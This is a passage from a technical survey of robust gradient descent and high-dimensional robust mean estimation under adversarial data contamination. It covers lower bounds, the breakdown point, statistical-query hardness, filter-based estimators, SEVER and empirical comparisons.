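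The proof by Gao and colleagues has a small flaw. It uses a pair of worlds, and in one of them the average loss is flat, so every point minimizes it. An algorithm that always returns the other world's minimizer is therefore correct in both. Using mirror-image worlds instead fixes the proof without changing the rate.

Strong convexity reduces the damage because the gradient grows with distance from the minimizer. Let the average gradient be μx − s√ε in one world and μx + s√ε in the other, so that the minimizers lie at s√ε/μ and −s√ε/μ. The difference again comes entirely from rare gradients, which the adversary replaces with μx. Any answer x then has an excess loss of at least

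εs²/(2μ)

in one of the worlds, and lies at least s√ε/μ from the minimizer there. With s = μ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the loss is 0.005 and the distance 0.1. The previous section's guarantee for clipping under strong contamination allowed a loss of 0.08, so for noise along one direction, any better algorithm could improve on that guarantee by at most a factor of 16.

Corruption also makes it harder to check whether an algorithm has found a stationary point, which a user could do by testing whether the gradients there have mean zero. With clean Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction, detecting a mean of fixed length δ takes on the order of √d/δ² samples, many fewer than estimating it. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, prove that the number rises to order d if an adversary can corrupt a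 fraction δ/100 of the samples. In 10,000 dimensions, √d is 100, so the test loses most of its advantage over estimating the whole gradient.

### Why adaptive queries do not help

Unlike an estimator working from a fixed sample, an optimization algorithm can choose where to query its next gradient. Jiang and colleagues prove that this freedom does not remove the error floor. Their Proposition 3 covers the causal adversary, which makes at most q replacements in T steps.

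The two worlds have the objectives

f₊(x) = (m/(2R))(x − R)² and f₋(x) = (m/(2R))(x + R)²

and the algorithm starts at 0, a distance R from either minimizer. Most of the time, the oracle answers (m/R)x in both worlds. With probability ρ = q/(2T), it adds −m/ρ in the first world or m/ρ in the second. Only these rare answers reveal which world the algorithm is in. The adversary replaces each of them with (m/R)x until it has used up its q replacements.

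With L = R = σ = 1, p = 2, T = 10,000 steps and q = 100, the construction uses m = 0.035. Most answers are 0.035x, but about 50 informative answers in the run add −7.1 or 7.1 to this. The adversary can replace 100 answers, twice that many. In general, the expected number of informative answers is q/2, so by Markov's inequality the adversary can replace all of them with probability at least ½.

Adaptive queries do not help. Suppose the algorithm runs in both worlds with the same random choices, and the informative answers arrive at the same steps. The first query is then the same in both worlds. If the adversary replaces every informative answer, the first reply is also the same, so the second query is the same, and so on up to the final output. Querying a different point, or the same point repeatedly, does not make informative answers more frequent or stop the adversary from recognizing them.

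When the outputs agree, the two gaps in function value add up to at least mR. In one of the worlds, the gap is therefore at least

(R/2) · min(LR, (σ/2)(q/(2T))^((p−1)/p))

with probability at least ¼. In the example, this is the 0.018 mentioned in the previous section. That figure is conservative, because in a long run the number of informative answers stays close to its average. The proof could make them almost twice as frequent and use the full variance allowance, which raises the bound to nearly 0.05. If R is chosen so that the curvature m/R equals μ, the original construction also gives a strongly convex bound of εσ²/(16μ) for p = 2.

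Jiang and colleagues use the same construction for heavy-tailed noise without an adversary. They make the informative gradients so rare, with a probability of order 1/T, that none may arrive during the run. In corrupted data the adversary hides these gradients, so ε plays the same role in the corrupted bounds as 1/T does in the clean ones.

The proof assumes that the algorithm receives only gradients. An exact comparison of f(0) with f(R) would show which world the algorithm is in, so methods with reliable function values can tolerate more corruption. Knowing who sent each gradient could also help, and a later section covers a separate lower bound for distributed methods that ignore this information.

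### The breakdown point and the error near it

At ε = ½, the adversary can make any two distributions indistinguishable by replacing half of the data from each with draws from the other. The algorithm then sees an equal mixture of the two in either case. If their means are a distance D apart, its error is at least D/2 in one of the cases. Since D can be arbitrarily large, so can the error, and no method can have a breakdown point above one half.

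Hampel formalized the breakdown point in 1971, and in 1982 Bickel and colleagues identified one half as its natural value for estimating a location, according to *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (Peng and Neykov, 2026). When more than half the data is corrupted, the goal can still be to return a short list of candidates that includes a good one, which is called list-decodable learning.

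When ε is just below one half, the error is finite but can be very large. The table shows the unavoidable error under Huber contamination in units of s. The second column is √(ε/(1 − 2ε)), and the third comes from the total variation distance between two Gaussians.

| Corruption fraction ε | Only the variance known | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.013 |
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
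| 0.40 | 1.4 | 0.97 |
| 0.49 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.499 | 15.8 | 2.9 |

At ε = 0.49 and s = 1, the clean value in the first world is 5.15 with probability 96% and 0 otherwise, and the adversary's values are all −5.15. Then 49% of the data are 5.15, 49% are −5.15 and 2% are 0. The mirror-image world produces the same data, so the true mean could be either 4.95 or −4.95. The variance is small despite the large values because nearly all the clean values are the same.

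Chen and colleagues prove lower bounds of this kind for strong contamination. If the noise has a finite p-th moment, for p ≥ 2, the error is at least of order ε^(1−1/p)/(1 − 2ε)^(1/p), so lighter tails also help near the breakdown point. For Gaussian noise, the error grows only as √(ln(1/(1 − 2ε))).

Heavy corruption also makes the remaining clean data less useful. Peng and Neykov prove that for Gaussian noise, the best achievable squared error is of order

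s²d/(n(1 − 2ε)) + s²ε² ln(e/(1 − 2ε))

The first term is what one would expect from n(1 − 2ε) clean samples. The adversary can plant εn samples that support a different mean as strongly as εn of the clean samples support the true one. These two groups cancel, so only the remaining n(1 − 2ε) samples help distinguish the two means. With a million samples and ε = 0.49, only 20,000 samples remain.

### Limits on efficient algorithms

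The bounds so far apply to algorithms with unlimited computing time. In high dimensions, an algorithm that reaches them may be too slow to use. The Tukey median is a point chosen to be close to the median of the data along every direction at once. For Gaussian data, its error is of order εs in any dimension, but computing it is NP-hard in general.

If the user knows only that the variance in every direction is at most s², polynomial-time algorithms can achieve the smallest possible error, up to a constant factor. Chen and colleagues achieve an error of order s√(ε/(1 − 2ε)) for all ε below one half, given enough samples. The best earlier polynomial-time guarantee was of order s√ε/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.49, the first formula gives 4.9s and the second gives 35s.

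For Gaussian noise under strong contamination, the information limit is an error of order sε, but polynomial-time algorithms probably cannot reach it. They achieve an error of order sε√(ln(1/ε)), and Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart prove that no polynomial-time statistical-query algorithm can close this gap. Such an algorithm cannot use individual samples, only approximate averages of functions over the distribution, such as the mean of a coordinate or of a product of two coordinates. This class is still broad, because many standard methods, including gradient descent and spectral methods, need only such averages.

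In their proof, the mean is shifted along one unknown direction. The adversary changes the data along that direction so that the low-order moments (the mean, the variance and the next few) match those of an unshifted Gaussian. The data are already Gaussian in all perpendicular directions. An algorithm that compares low-order moments therefore can't detect the shift, and the number of higher-order moments grows as a high power of d. Trying random directions also fails, because there are exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions and the data look Gaussian along almost all of them.

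To reach an error of order sε, a statistical-query algorithm needs either a number of queries of order d^(c(ln(1/ε))^(1/4)), for some constant c > 0, or extremely precise answers, which take a correspondingly large number of samples. The exponent grows without limit as ε falls, so no polynomial in d and 1/ε bounds this number of queries. But the exponent grows very slowly, as the fourth root of ln(1/ε) is 1.5 for ε = 1% and 1.9 for ε = one in a million, so we can infer little from the theorem about how many queries or samples a particular ε requires.

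The gap depends on the adversary's ability to delete samples. Suppose s = 1 and the true mean is shifted by Δ. To cancel the shift in the average, Huber's adversary must add values that average about −Δ/ε, which raises the variance by about Δ²/ε. Diluting the clean data lowers the variance by at most about ε. This decrease can offset the increase only if Δ is at most about ε, so a larger shift shows up in the variance. An adversary who can also delete extreme values can lower the variance by an amount of order ε ln(1/ε), which hides a shift of order ε√(ln(1/ε)). In Huber's model, a polynomial-time algorithm achieves error of order ε.

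For other problems, efficient algorithms need more data. If only k coordinates of a Gaussian mean are nonzero, slow algorithms can estimate it to a fixed accuracy from about k ln d samples, while the known polynomial-time ones need about k² ln d. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that statistical-query algorithms cannot avoid this nearly quadratic gap, even under Huber contamination.

These results are proven for statistical-query algorithms and are only evidence about other algorithms. Some fast algorithms fall outside this class, such as Gaussian elimination, which solves noise-free systems of linear equations modulo 2, a task that is provably hard for statistical-query algorithms. Recent work still relies on this kind of evidence. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* uses lower bounds for statistical-query algorithms and for low-degree polynomials,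 another restricted class of algorithms.

Linear regression is less settled, because it is still unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the best combination of error and sample size. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) considers inputs from a Gaussian distribution with unknown covariance. With on the order of d/ε² samples, an exponential-time algorithm achieves the optimal error, which is proportional to ε. A polynomial-time algorithm comes within a factor of ln(1/ε) of this error but needs about d²/ε² samples. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the two sample sizes are roughly 100 million and a trillion, ignoring constants and logarithms.

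For gradients with Gaussian noise in many dimensions, the computational gap is much smaller than the factor of order √d that clipping loses. The gap's factor, √(ln(1/ε)), is only 2.1 when ε is 1% and 3.7 when ε is one in a million.

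## Robust mean estimation: finding corruption by its direction

When the oracle returns many gradients at the same point, the task is to estimate the mean of the clean ones. Clipping can leave an error that grows as √d because it uses only the length of each vector separately. Other estimators use all the vectors together to find the direction in which the corrupt ones push the mean. Their error can stay at order s√ε in any number of dimensions, which is the best possible when the user knows only the variance.

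### The variance that a shift requires

Suppose a share ε of the vectors is corrupt and moves the sample mean by Δ in some direction. Since the corrupt vectors make up only a share ε of the average, they must lie Δ/ε away from the clean ones along that direction, on average. They therefore add about

ε(Δ/ε)² = Δ²/ε

to the variance of the sample in that direction. The exact amount is at least (1 − ε)Δ²/ε, and it is larger if the corrupt vectors also differ from one another.

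For ε = 0.01 and Δ = s, the corrupt vectors lie 100s away and raise the variance along their common direction from s² to about 100s². Checking the variance along that direction therefore reveals the corruption, even in 10,000 dimensions, where checking lengths would miss it because a typical clean error is also about 100s long.

The adversary can avoid this increase by pointing its vectors in random directions, but then they mostly cancel out. In a sample of a million, 10,000 corrupt vectors of length 100s with random directions average to a vector of length about s, so they move the sample mean by only 0.01s. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that an estimator only has to find the corrupt vectors that push the mean in the same direction.

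By the same inequality, if the variance of the whole sample is at most V in every direction, the corrupt vectors moved the mean by at most √(εV/(1 − ε)). With V = 9s² and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.30s. An adversary who also deletes clean vectors can move the mean by about another 0.10s. Both amounts are of order s√ε and do not depend on d.

### The filter

The largest variance in any direction is the largest eigenvalue of the sample's covariance matrix, and the matching eigenvector gives the direction. The power method can find both by repeatedly multiplying a random starting vector by the matrix until the vector's direction settles.

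In 2016, two research groups independently published the first polynomial-time estimators that withstand a constant share of corruption in high dimensions. The filter comes from one of these groups. In the randomized form that Diakonikolas and Kane describe, it has six steps:

1. Compute the mean of the remaining vectors.
2. Compute their covariance matrix, its largest eigenvalue and the matching eigenvector v, scaled to length 1.
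3. If the eigenvalue is below a threshold, return the mean and stop.
4. Otherwise, give each vector x the score (v · (x − mean))², its squared distance from the mean along v.
5. Remove each vector with a probability equal to its score divided by the highest score.
6. Return to step 1.

For example, a sample might contain a million vectors in 10,000 dimensions, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s in each coordinate, of which 1% are corrupt and lie 100s from the true mean in one direction. The corrupt vectors shift the sample mean by s, so each is 99s from it and has a score of 9,801s². The clean vectors' scores average 2s². The first round removes all 10,000 corrupt vectors and about 200 of the 990,000 clean ones. The largest variance is then close to s², and the filter stops.

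An adversary can make the filter run for more rounds by placing its vectors at different distances and in several directions. Every round removes at least the vector with the highest score, so the filter always stops. Diakonikolas and Kane report that a few rounds usually suffice on real data sets with planted outliers. The filter can also reduce the weights of high-scoring vectors instead of removing them at random. This makes the guarantee certain rather than probable, but it may take as many as εn rounds.

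The threshold depends on what the user knows about the noise. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) uses 9s² for noise known only to have variance at most s² in every direction. The threshold can be much lower if the noise is Gaussian with variance exactly s² in every direction, and the paper's code then uses s²(1 + 3ε ln(1/ε)), or 1.14s² for ε = 0.01. At that threshold, added vectors can shift the mean by at most about 0.04s without raising the variance above it.

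### Why the filter removes enough corrupt vectors

The filter also discards some clean vectors, so it works only if losing a few of them does little harm. Diakonikolas and Kane call this property stability. In units where s = 1, a clean sample is (ε, δ)-stable if, after the removal of any share ε of it, the remaining vectors satisfy two conditions in every direction:

- their mean is within δ of the true mean;
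- their mean squared distance from the true mean is within δ²/ε of 1.

Large samples are stable with high probability. If the noise has tails like a Gaussian's and its covariance is known, δ is of order ε√(ln(1/ε)) once n reaches the order of d/ε². If the user knows only a bound on the variance, δ is of order √ε, and about d/ε vectors are enough. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, these sample sizes come to about 100 million and one million, ignoring constants and logarithms. When the clean vectors are stable and the largest variance in the corrupted sample is at most 1 + λ, the sample mean has an error of order at most δ + √(ελ), where the second term again comes from the variance inequality.

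Stability also ensures that the filter removes more corrupt weight than clean weight. Suppose the largest variance is 1 + λ, with λ at least 8δ²/ε. The scores of all n vectors then add up to (1 + λ)n. The clean vectors' scores add up to only slightly more than n, because their own variance is close to 1 and the shift of the mean adds at most about δ² + ελ per vector. The corrupt vectors' scores therefore add up to at least ⅔λn.

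For small λ, the ordinary scores of the clean vectors can still exceed this amount. The version of the filter in the proof therefore keeps only the εn highest scores and sets the rest to zero. At most εn vectors are corrupt, so the sum of the kept scores is at least the sum of the corrupt vectors' original scores. Any εn clean vectors contribute only about 2δ²n/ε, because stability ensures that removing them barely changes the average clean score. Corrupt vectors therefore account for at least half of the total kept score.

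On average, each round thus removes at least as many corrupt vectors as clean ones. There are only εn corrupt vectors, so the expected number of clean vectors removed over the whole run is also at most εn. A single run can remove more, but with probability at least ⅔, the number of missing clean vectors never exceeds 6εn.

### Simpler estimators

Several older estimators are faster and simpler. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate. For Gaussian noise, its error in each coordinate is at most of order εs, but the total error across d coordinates can reach order εs√d. The median also requires roughly symmetric noise, because otherwise it differs from the mean even in clean data. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. It does not require symmetry, but if only the variance is known, its error can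 reach order s√ε in every coordinate.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the sampled vectors. The unit vectors from this point toward the sampled vectors sum to zero. When the task is to estimate a mean, clipped SGD with a very low threshold settles where the same condition holds, so the geometric median has the same error under Gaussian noise, εs√d/(1 − ε).

Skewed noise biases the geometric median even without an adversary. *On the distance between mean and geometric median in high dimensions* (2025) finds that this bias is often mild in high dimensions, which agrees with the earlier experiment on clipping skewed noise in 100 dimensions. The paper also notes that the geometric median may not be robust if the corruption affects different coordinates in different vectors instead of replacing whole vectors.

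Median-of-means divides the sample into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (De Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) analyzes it in one dimension, using more than 2εn groups so that most contain no corrupt value. With 2.5εn groups and ε = 0.01, each group has 40 values, and corrupt values can affect at most 40% of the groups. In a large sample, the median then lies between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the clean group averages, which is within 0.47s of the true mean for any noise with standard deviation s.

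De Juan and Mazuelas prove that the error of median-of-means has the best possible order when the noise has finite variance or only a finite lower moment. When the noise has Gaussian-like tails but may be skewed, its error is of order ε^(2/3), while the trimmed mean achieves ε√(ln(1/ε)). The averages of larger groups are distributed more symmetrically, so their median is closer to their mean, but each corrupt value then spoils a larger group. These guarantees hold for corruption fractions up to 0.4 for median-of-means and 0.13 for the trimmed mean.

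The table compares the estimators in d dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms in the sample sizes and running times. The column of values gives the error for ε = 1% and d = 10,000. The sample size is the number of vectors at which the sampling error matches the floor, so estimators with a higher floor need fewer vectors.

| Estimator | Noise assumption | Order of the error | Value | Sample size | Running time |
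|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | Gaussian | εs√d | 1.0s | 1/ε² | nd |
| Geometric median | Gaussian | εs√d | 1.0s | 1/ε² | nd per iteration |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | Finite variance | s√(εd) | 10s | 1/ε | nd |
| Coordinate-wise median-of-means | Finite variance | s√(εd) | 10s | 1/ε | nd |
| Filter | Finite variance, s known | s√ε | 0.10s | d/ε | nd per power-method step |
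| Filter | Gaussian-like tails, covariance known | sε√(ln(1/ε)) | 0.021s | d/ε² | nd per power-method step |

### Experiments from 2018 and 2025

In 1997, Peter Huber complained that existing robust regression methods seemed too slow even for a data set of 2,000 rows and 50 columns. Diakonikolas and colleagues set out to address this complaint. Their first attempt to implement the 2016 filter failed in many realistic cases because its cautious thresholds removed no outliers. They then adjusted the removal threshold until the filter discarded between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the data. They also measured distances along v from the median instead of the mean, because outliers distort the mean.

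For mean estimation, they used Gaussian data in 100 to 400 dimensions, with ε = 0.1 and 1,000 times as many vectors as dimensions. The filter was almost exactly as accurate as the average of the clean vectors, whose error at this sample size is about 0.03s. The errors of the plain mean, the geometric median and two other methods grew with the dimension. The other 2016 group's recursive method came closer to the filter's accuracy but did not match it.

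They also estimated covariance matrices in up to 100 dimensions with ε = 0.05. Here the filter checks for unusual values in products of pairs of coordinates. In the higher dimensions, its error was about 0.0001 above that of the clean sample, compared with 0.1 to 2 above for the recursive method.

In a third experiment, they added outliers to genetic data from about 1,400 Europeans. An earlier study had shown that plotting these data along their two main directions of variation produces something resembling a map of Europe. The outliers destroyed the map, and the filter mostly restored it. But the filter also removed some people who belonged to the original data, particularly those from Eastern Europe and from Turkey, which had only four people in the data. Like clipping, the filter can discard a small group that differs consistently from the rest.

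In all these tests the outliers came from fixed distributions, and in the tests of the mean there were far more vectors than dimensions. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, tested fewer vectors. When 10% of 500 vectors in 500 dimensions were corrupt, the plain mean had an error of 2.47 (for s = 1). The filter with its original threshold had an error of 13.49, more than five times the plain mean's.

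The failure comes from the threshold. With as many vectors as dimensions, the largest variance in a clean Gaussian sample is about 4 instead of 1, because some direction always fits the random errors. The original threshold for ε = 0.1 is 1.69, so the filter keeps discarding clean vectors. Anderson and Phillips raised the threshold to

(1 + √(d/n) + 10/√n)²

which is about 6 here, and the error fell to 1.07. The average of the 450 clean vectors would have an error of about 1.05. The higher threshold gives the adversary more room. By the variance inequality, it could shift the mean by about 0.75 without detection, though this is still less than the sampling error.

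The coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median did much worse when the corrupt vectors formed a cluster as far from the mean as the clean ones. Median-of-means did surprisingly well at low corruption, but quickly got worse as corruption increased. When the adversary only deleted clean vectors, no method beat the plain mean, because deletion leaves no outliers to find, as in the earlier example of the ten largest measurements.

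### Corruption close to one half

The filter's guarantee assumes that the corruption fraction ε is small. When ε is large, a low variance no longer ensures that the mean is accurate. Suppose 45% of the vectors are corrupt, and the corrupt vectors all lie at one point. An estimator that may discard 45% of the sample can keep all the corrupt vectors and the clean ones nearest to them. The vectors it keeps have a low variance, but their mean is close to the corrupt point.

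In *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026) study methods that gradually adjust the weights of the vectors to reduce the largest variance. They prove that four such methods reach an accurate mean if the share of weight they may discard, which must slightly exceed ε, is below one third. A 2020 paper had shown that above this limit, methods of this kind can get stuck arbitrarily far from the best weights. In simulations with corrupt vectors 3s from the mean, all four methods came close to the average of the clean vectors for ε up to 0.3 and failed between 0.3 and 0.4. At 0.45 and above, the methods found weights that gave a lower variance than that of the clean vectors, but the wrong mean.

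Modified filters tolerate any ε below one half, but their error grows faster than the optimal order as ε nears that limit. One of them has an error of order s√ε/(1 − 2ε)^(3/2), which is about 250s at ε = 0.49, where the optimal order is 4.9s. The estimator of Chen and colleagues reaches the optimal order with a different method.

It looks for a set of n vectors that agrees with the data in at least (1 − ε)n places and has variance at most s² in every direction. The original clean sample is one such set, apart from sampling error. Any other must share at least a fraction a = 1 − 2ε of its vectors with the clean sample. The mean of the shared vectors lies within s√((1 − a)/a) of the mean of either set, so the two means differ by at most

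2s√((1 − a)/a) = 2s√(2ε/(1 − 2ε))

For ε = 0.49 this is 14s. Earlier proofs focused on the vectors that the two sets do not share, which gives a good bound only when ε is small.

Searching through all possible sets would take far too long. Chen and colleagues use the sum-of-squares method, which replaces the search with a semidefinite program, an optimization over matrices that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The solution is not an actual set of vectors, but the bound still applies to it because every step of their version of the proof follows from the fact that squares are never negative.

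With only the variance bounded, the method needs on the order of d ln d vectors, plus enough to make the sampling error s√(d/n) small. It can benefit from lighter tails by using more moments, but with each additional moment, the number of vectors it needs grows as a higher power of d. For Gaussian noise, this power increases as ε approaches one half. Semidefinite programs are also slow in practice. Anderson and Phillips tested a simpler one that took about 20 minutes for 500 vectors in 500 dimensions, while the filter took 0.2 seconds.

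### Unknown covariance

The filter achieves its smallest errors only when the user knows how much variance the clean data has in each direction. Suppose the user knows only that this variance is at most s², and in one direction it is 0.5s². The adversary can then add another 0.5s² in that direction without pushing the total above s². With ε = 0.01, this allows a shift of 0.07s, compared with 0.04s when the covariance is known. With ε = 0.0001, the two shifts are 0.007s and 0.0005s, so the relative disadvantage of not knowing the covariance grows as corruption becomes rarer.

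Oliveira and colleagues explain that not knowing the covariance generally adds an error of order s√ε, however light the tails are. Lower bounds for statistical-query algorithms suggest that no efficient method can avoid this error with far fewer than d² samples. But if the noise is equally strong in every direction, the methods of Oliveira and colleagues achieve the optimal rate even when its strength is unknown, because adding the same constant to the variance in every direction does not change which direction has the largest variance.

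With enough data, the user can estimate the covariance first. The procedure in *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024) starts by symmetrizing the sample, for example by taking differences between pairs of vectors, so that the unknown mean cancels. It then estimates the covariance robustly, rescales the data so that the noise is about equal in every direction, and runs an ordinary robust mean estimator. For the covariance step, the filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues needs on the order of d²/ε² vectors, which is about a trillion for d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01.

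Anderson and Phillips had too little data for this and rescaled by the average variance of the whole sample instead. They rejected a more robust estimate of this variance because it was often too low, which made the filter repeatedly discard clean vectors.

Skipping the covariance step can be a problem if small errors matter in directions with little noise. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* measures the error in each direction relative to the standard deviation of the noise there. In these units, a fast robust mean estimator without a covariance estimate guarantees only an error of order √(εκ), where κ is the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest. For ε = 0.01 and κ = 100, √(εκ) is one standard deviation.

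### Speed and memory

Each power-method step multiplies every vector in the sample by the current direction and then combines the results. For a million vectors in 10,000 dimensions, this takes about 20 billion multiplications. The fastest known method, from 2019, takes total time proportional to nd, apart from logarithmic factors. It scores each vector along many directions at once, so it needs fewer rounds. In Anderson and Phillips's tests with 500 vectors, it was slightly more accurate than the filter but took 0.71 seconds, compared with 0.20 for the filter and 0.0002 for the plain mean. Its speed advantage may appear only in larger problems.

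The 2026 methods of Oliveira and colleagues need one top eigenvector per step, and an approximate one is enough. They also adapt to the tails of the noise without knowing how many moments are finite. If the covariance is known, their error is of order

σ/√n + s√(ln(3/δ)/n) + sₚε^(1−1/p)

for whichever p ≥ 2 gives the smallest value, where δ is now the permitted probability of failure and sₚ bounds the p-th moment of the noise along any direction. The total noise σ appears only in a term that shrinks as the sample grows, while the floor, unlike clipping's, depends only on the noise along single directions.

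With the step sizes from the theory, one of the four methods converges much faster than the others, but each of its steps requires solving an optimization problem with an n × n matrix. All four methods need more steps as the longest vector gets longer, and the adversary controls that length. Removing extremely long vectors first keeps the adversary from driving up the number of steps, so a length test is still useful.

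The filter also needs more memory than clipping, because it reuses the same vectors in every round. A million vectors in 10,000 dimensions take up 40 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The power method avoids storing the covariance matrix, which would take another 0.4 gigabytes. Clipping needs to store only a 40-kilobyte running total and the current vector.

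## Gradient descent with robustly estimated gradients

A robust mean estimator can take the place of the average in every step of gradient descent. At the current point x(t), the algorithm collects the gradients of many examples, estimates the mean of the clean ones and moves against that estimate, ĝ:

x(t+1) = x(t) − η ĝ(x(t))

The estimation error ĝ(x) − ∇f(x) is then the bias of the iteration, and with a filter it is of order s√ε. In the earlier example of Gaussian noise in 10,000 directions, with s = μ = 1 and ε = 0.01, a gradient error of 0.1 allows a gap in function value of 0.005, compared with 0.51 for clipping at its best.

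A robust estimator's guarantee holds with high probability at a point chosen before the data arrive, but in gradient descent x(t) depends on the data from earlier steps. If every step reuses the same examples, the iterates could drift toward points where the estimate is poor. This problem does not arise when estimating a single mean, and the three designs below deal with it in different ways.

### A fresh batch for every step

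Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, split the data into batches and use a different one for each step. The batch for step t is therefore independent of x(t), and the ordinary guarantee applies. They assume Huber contamination, under which every large batch contains about the same share of corrupt examples.

Their analysis allows the estimation error to grow with the distance from the minimizer, up to α‖x − x\*‖ + β. Linear regression needs this allowance. For an input vector u with label y, the gradient is (u · x − y)u, and far from x\* the prediction error u · x − y is large and varies a lot between examples. With step size 2/(L + μ), each step satisfies

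‖x(t+1) − x\*‖ ≤ ((L − μ + 2α)/(L + μ)) ‖x(t) − x\*‖ + 2β/(L + μ)

If α is below μ, the distance to the minimizer shrinks geometrically until it levels off at β/(μ − α) or less. The guarantee fails when α is above μ, because the error can then outweigh the pull toward the minimizer. In linear regression α is of order L√(ε ln d), so ε must be below roughly (μ/L)²/ln d. For L/μ = 100 and d = 10,000, that is about one corrupt example in 100,000, ignoring constants. Logistic regression avoids this restriction because its prediction errors never exceed 1.

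Prasad and colleagues estimate each gradient with the recursive method that the second research group published in 2016. The method discards extreme vectors, finds the half of the dimensions in which the remaining vectors vary most, and takes their plain average in the other half, where corruption can do little harm. It repeats these steps on the high-variance half until one dimension remains. The error is of order s√(ε ln d), about three times s√ε for d = 10,000.

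Using each batch only once leaves little data for each gradient estimate. With L/μ = 100, reducing the distance by a factor of 1,000 takes 346 steps even with exact gradients, so each estimate can use less than 0.3% of the data. Prasad and colleagues regard this splitting as a device for the proof and expect that a more complicated argument could avoid it.

If the inputs u of a linear regression are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the solution x\* is the mean of yu, so a robust estimator could find it in one step, without gradient descent. But the label y contains the whole signal u · x\*, so the noise in yu grows with the length of x\*. If the label noise has variance 1, the error is larger than with gradient descent by a factor of √(1 + 2‖x\*‖²), which is 141 if all 10,000 coefficients equal 1. Gradient descent avoids this factor because the model already predicts most of the signal near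 the minimizer, leaving only the prediction errors.

In simulations with 10% corruption, Prasad and colleagues drew the corrupt inputs with a standard deviation d times too large and set their labels to zero. All the competing methods, including the one-step estimate, became less accurate as the dimension grew. They also covered parts of each face photograph in a set with ten square blocks and reconstructed it from 20 basis images. Their method had a root-mean-square error of 0.09, compared with 0.21 for least squares, 0.13 for a method designed for this task, and 0.05 for the best possible reconstruction. None of the outliers were designed to counter the defense, so these tests were easier than the worst case the theory covers.

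### SEVER: fit, filter and refit

A filter has to go through all its vectors several times, while a step of SGD may need only one example. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, therefore filter only after training has finished. Their algorithm, SEVER, works with any training method that finds an approximate stationary point:

1. Fit the model to the remaining examples in the usual way.
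2. Compute the gradient of each example's loss at the fitted parameters.
3. Apply one round of the filter to these gradients and remove examples with high scores.
4. Refit, and stop when the filter finds nothing to remove.

The fitted parameters are a good place to check for corruption because the average gradient over all examples is zero there. If the clean gradients average g, the corrupt ones must average −((1 − ε)/ε)g to cancel them. The gap between these averages raises the variance along g, and the filter searches for directions of high variance. If it finds none, g is at most of order s√ε, so the fitted parameters are almost stationary for the clean data too.

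With probability at least 9/10, SEVER returns a point where the true gradient has length of order s√ε, plus any error the training method leaves, even if the function is non-convex. If the function is convex on a domain of diameter D, the excess loss is of order Ds√ε. If it is strongly convex, the excess loss is of order εs²/μ, which matches the lower bound up to a constant.

The bound s has to hold throughout the domain, so in linear regression a large domain makes the guarantee weak. For strongly convex functions, Diakonikolas and colleagues avoid this by running SEVER repeatedly. Each run roughly locates the minimizer, and the next searches a smaller region where the noise is lower.

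### Length against direction in SEVER's experiments

The experiments compared SEVER with methods that fit, filter and refit in the same way but score examples by the size of the loss, the distance of the input from the average input, or the length of the gradient. The gradient-length method differs from SEVER only in using length instead of direction, so comparing the two is directly relevant to the weakness of clipping.

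For regression, Diakonikolas and colleagues used drug research data with 3,084 training examples in 410 dimensions. They designed the outliers to make the fitted model always predict zero, then tuned them to evade the competing methods. With 10% outliers, SEVER had a mean squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 without added outliers. Most alternatives did worse than removing nothing, because the outliers' scores lay in the middle of the clean scores. These methods therefore discarded mainly clean examples, which made the outliers a larger share of the remaining data. Outliers tuned against SEVER raised its error only slightly.

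The second test was a spam filter trained on 4,137 emails with 5,116 features. It used a support vector machine, a classifier that ignores examples it already classifies correctly by a sufficient margin. An algorithm designed to evade common outlier detectors generated the attacks. With 1% outliers, SEVER's highest error across 96 versions of the attack was 7.34%, while the alternatives reached 13.43% to 20.48%. The error without outliers was 3%.

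With 3% outliers, SEVER's error was at most 7% on 42 of 48 attacks but rose to 13.53% in the worst case. In the other six attacks, the first model classified some outliers correctly, so their gradients were zero and the filter missed them. Once the filter had removed the other outliers, the refitted model misclassified the remaining ones and their gradients became large, but two rounds of removal were too few to eliminate them. With a third round, the error on all six attacks was at most 7.4%. Gradients at a single point therefore reveal only the examples that distort the model at that point.

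These results are better than the theory would suggest. For d = 5,116 and ε = 0.01, d/ε is about 510,000, more than 100 times the number of emails. One likely reason is that Diakonikolas and colleagues removed a fixed share of the examples in each round, based on the known corruption fraction, instead of using a variance threshold. That threshold was the part of the filter that failed in Anderson and Phillips's experiments with small samples. Diakonikolas and colleagues also used clean data to choose the strength of regularization, a penalty on large parameters. Both steps would be harder for a user with only corrupted data.

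### Gradients on a fixed grid

SEVER removes examples permanently, so its guarantee requires a single set of clean examples that is well behaved at every point of the domain. To ensure this, Diakonikolas and colleagues assume that every example's loss is smooth and that no gradient error is longer than some ρ, which excludes Gaussian noise because it is unbounded. They derive a sample size of order dρ²/(εs²), ignoring logarithms. If the noise has standard deviation s in each of d directions, ρ is at least s√d, so the sample size is at least of order d²/ε.

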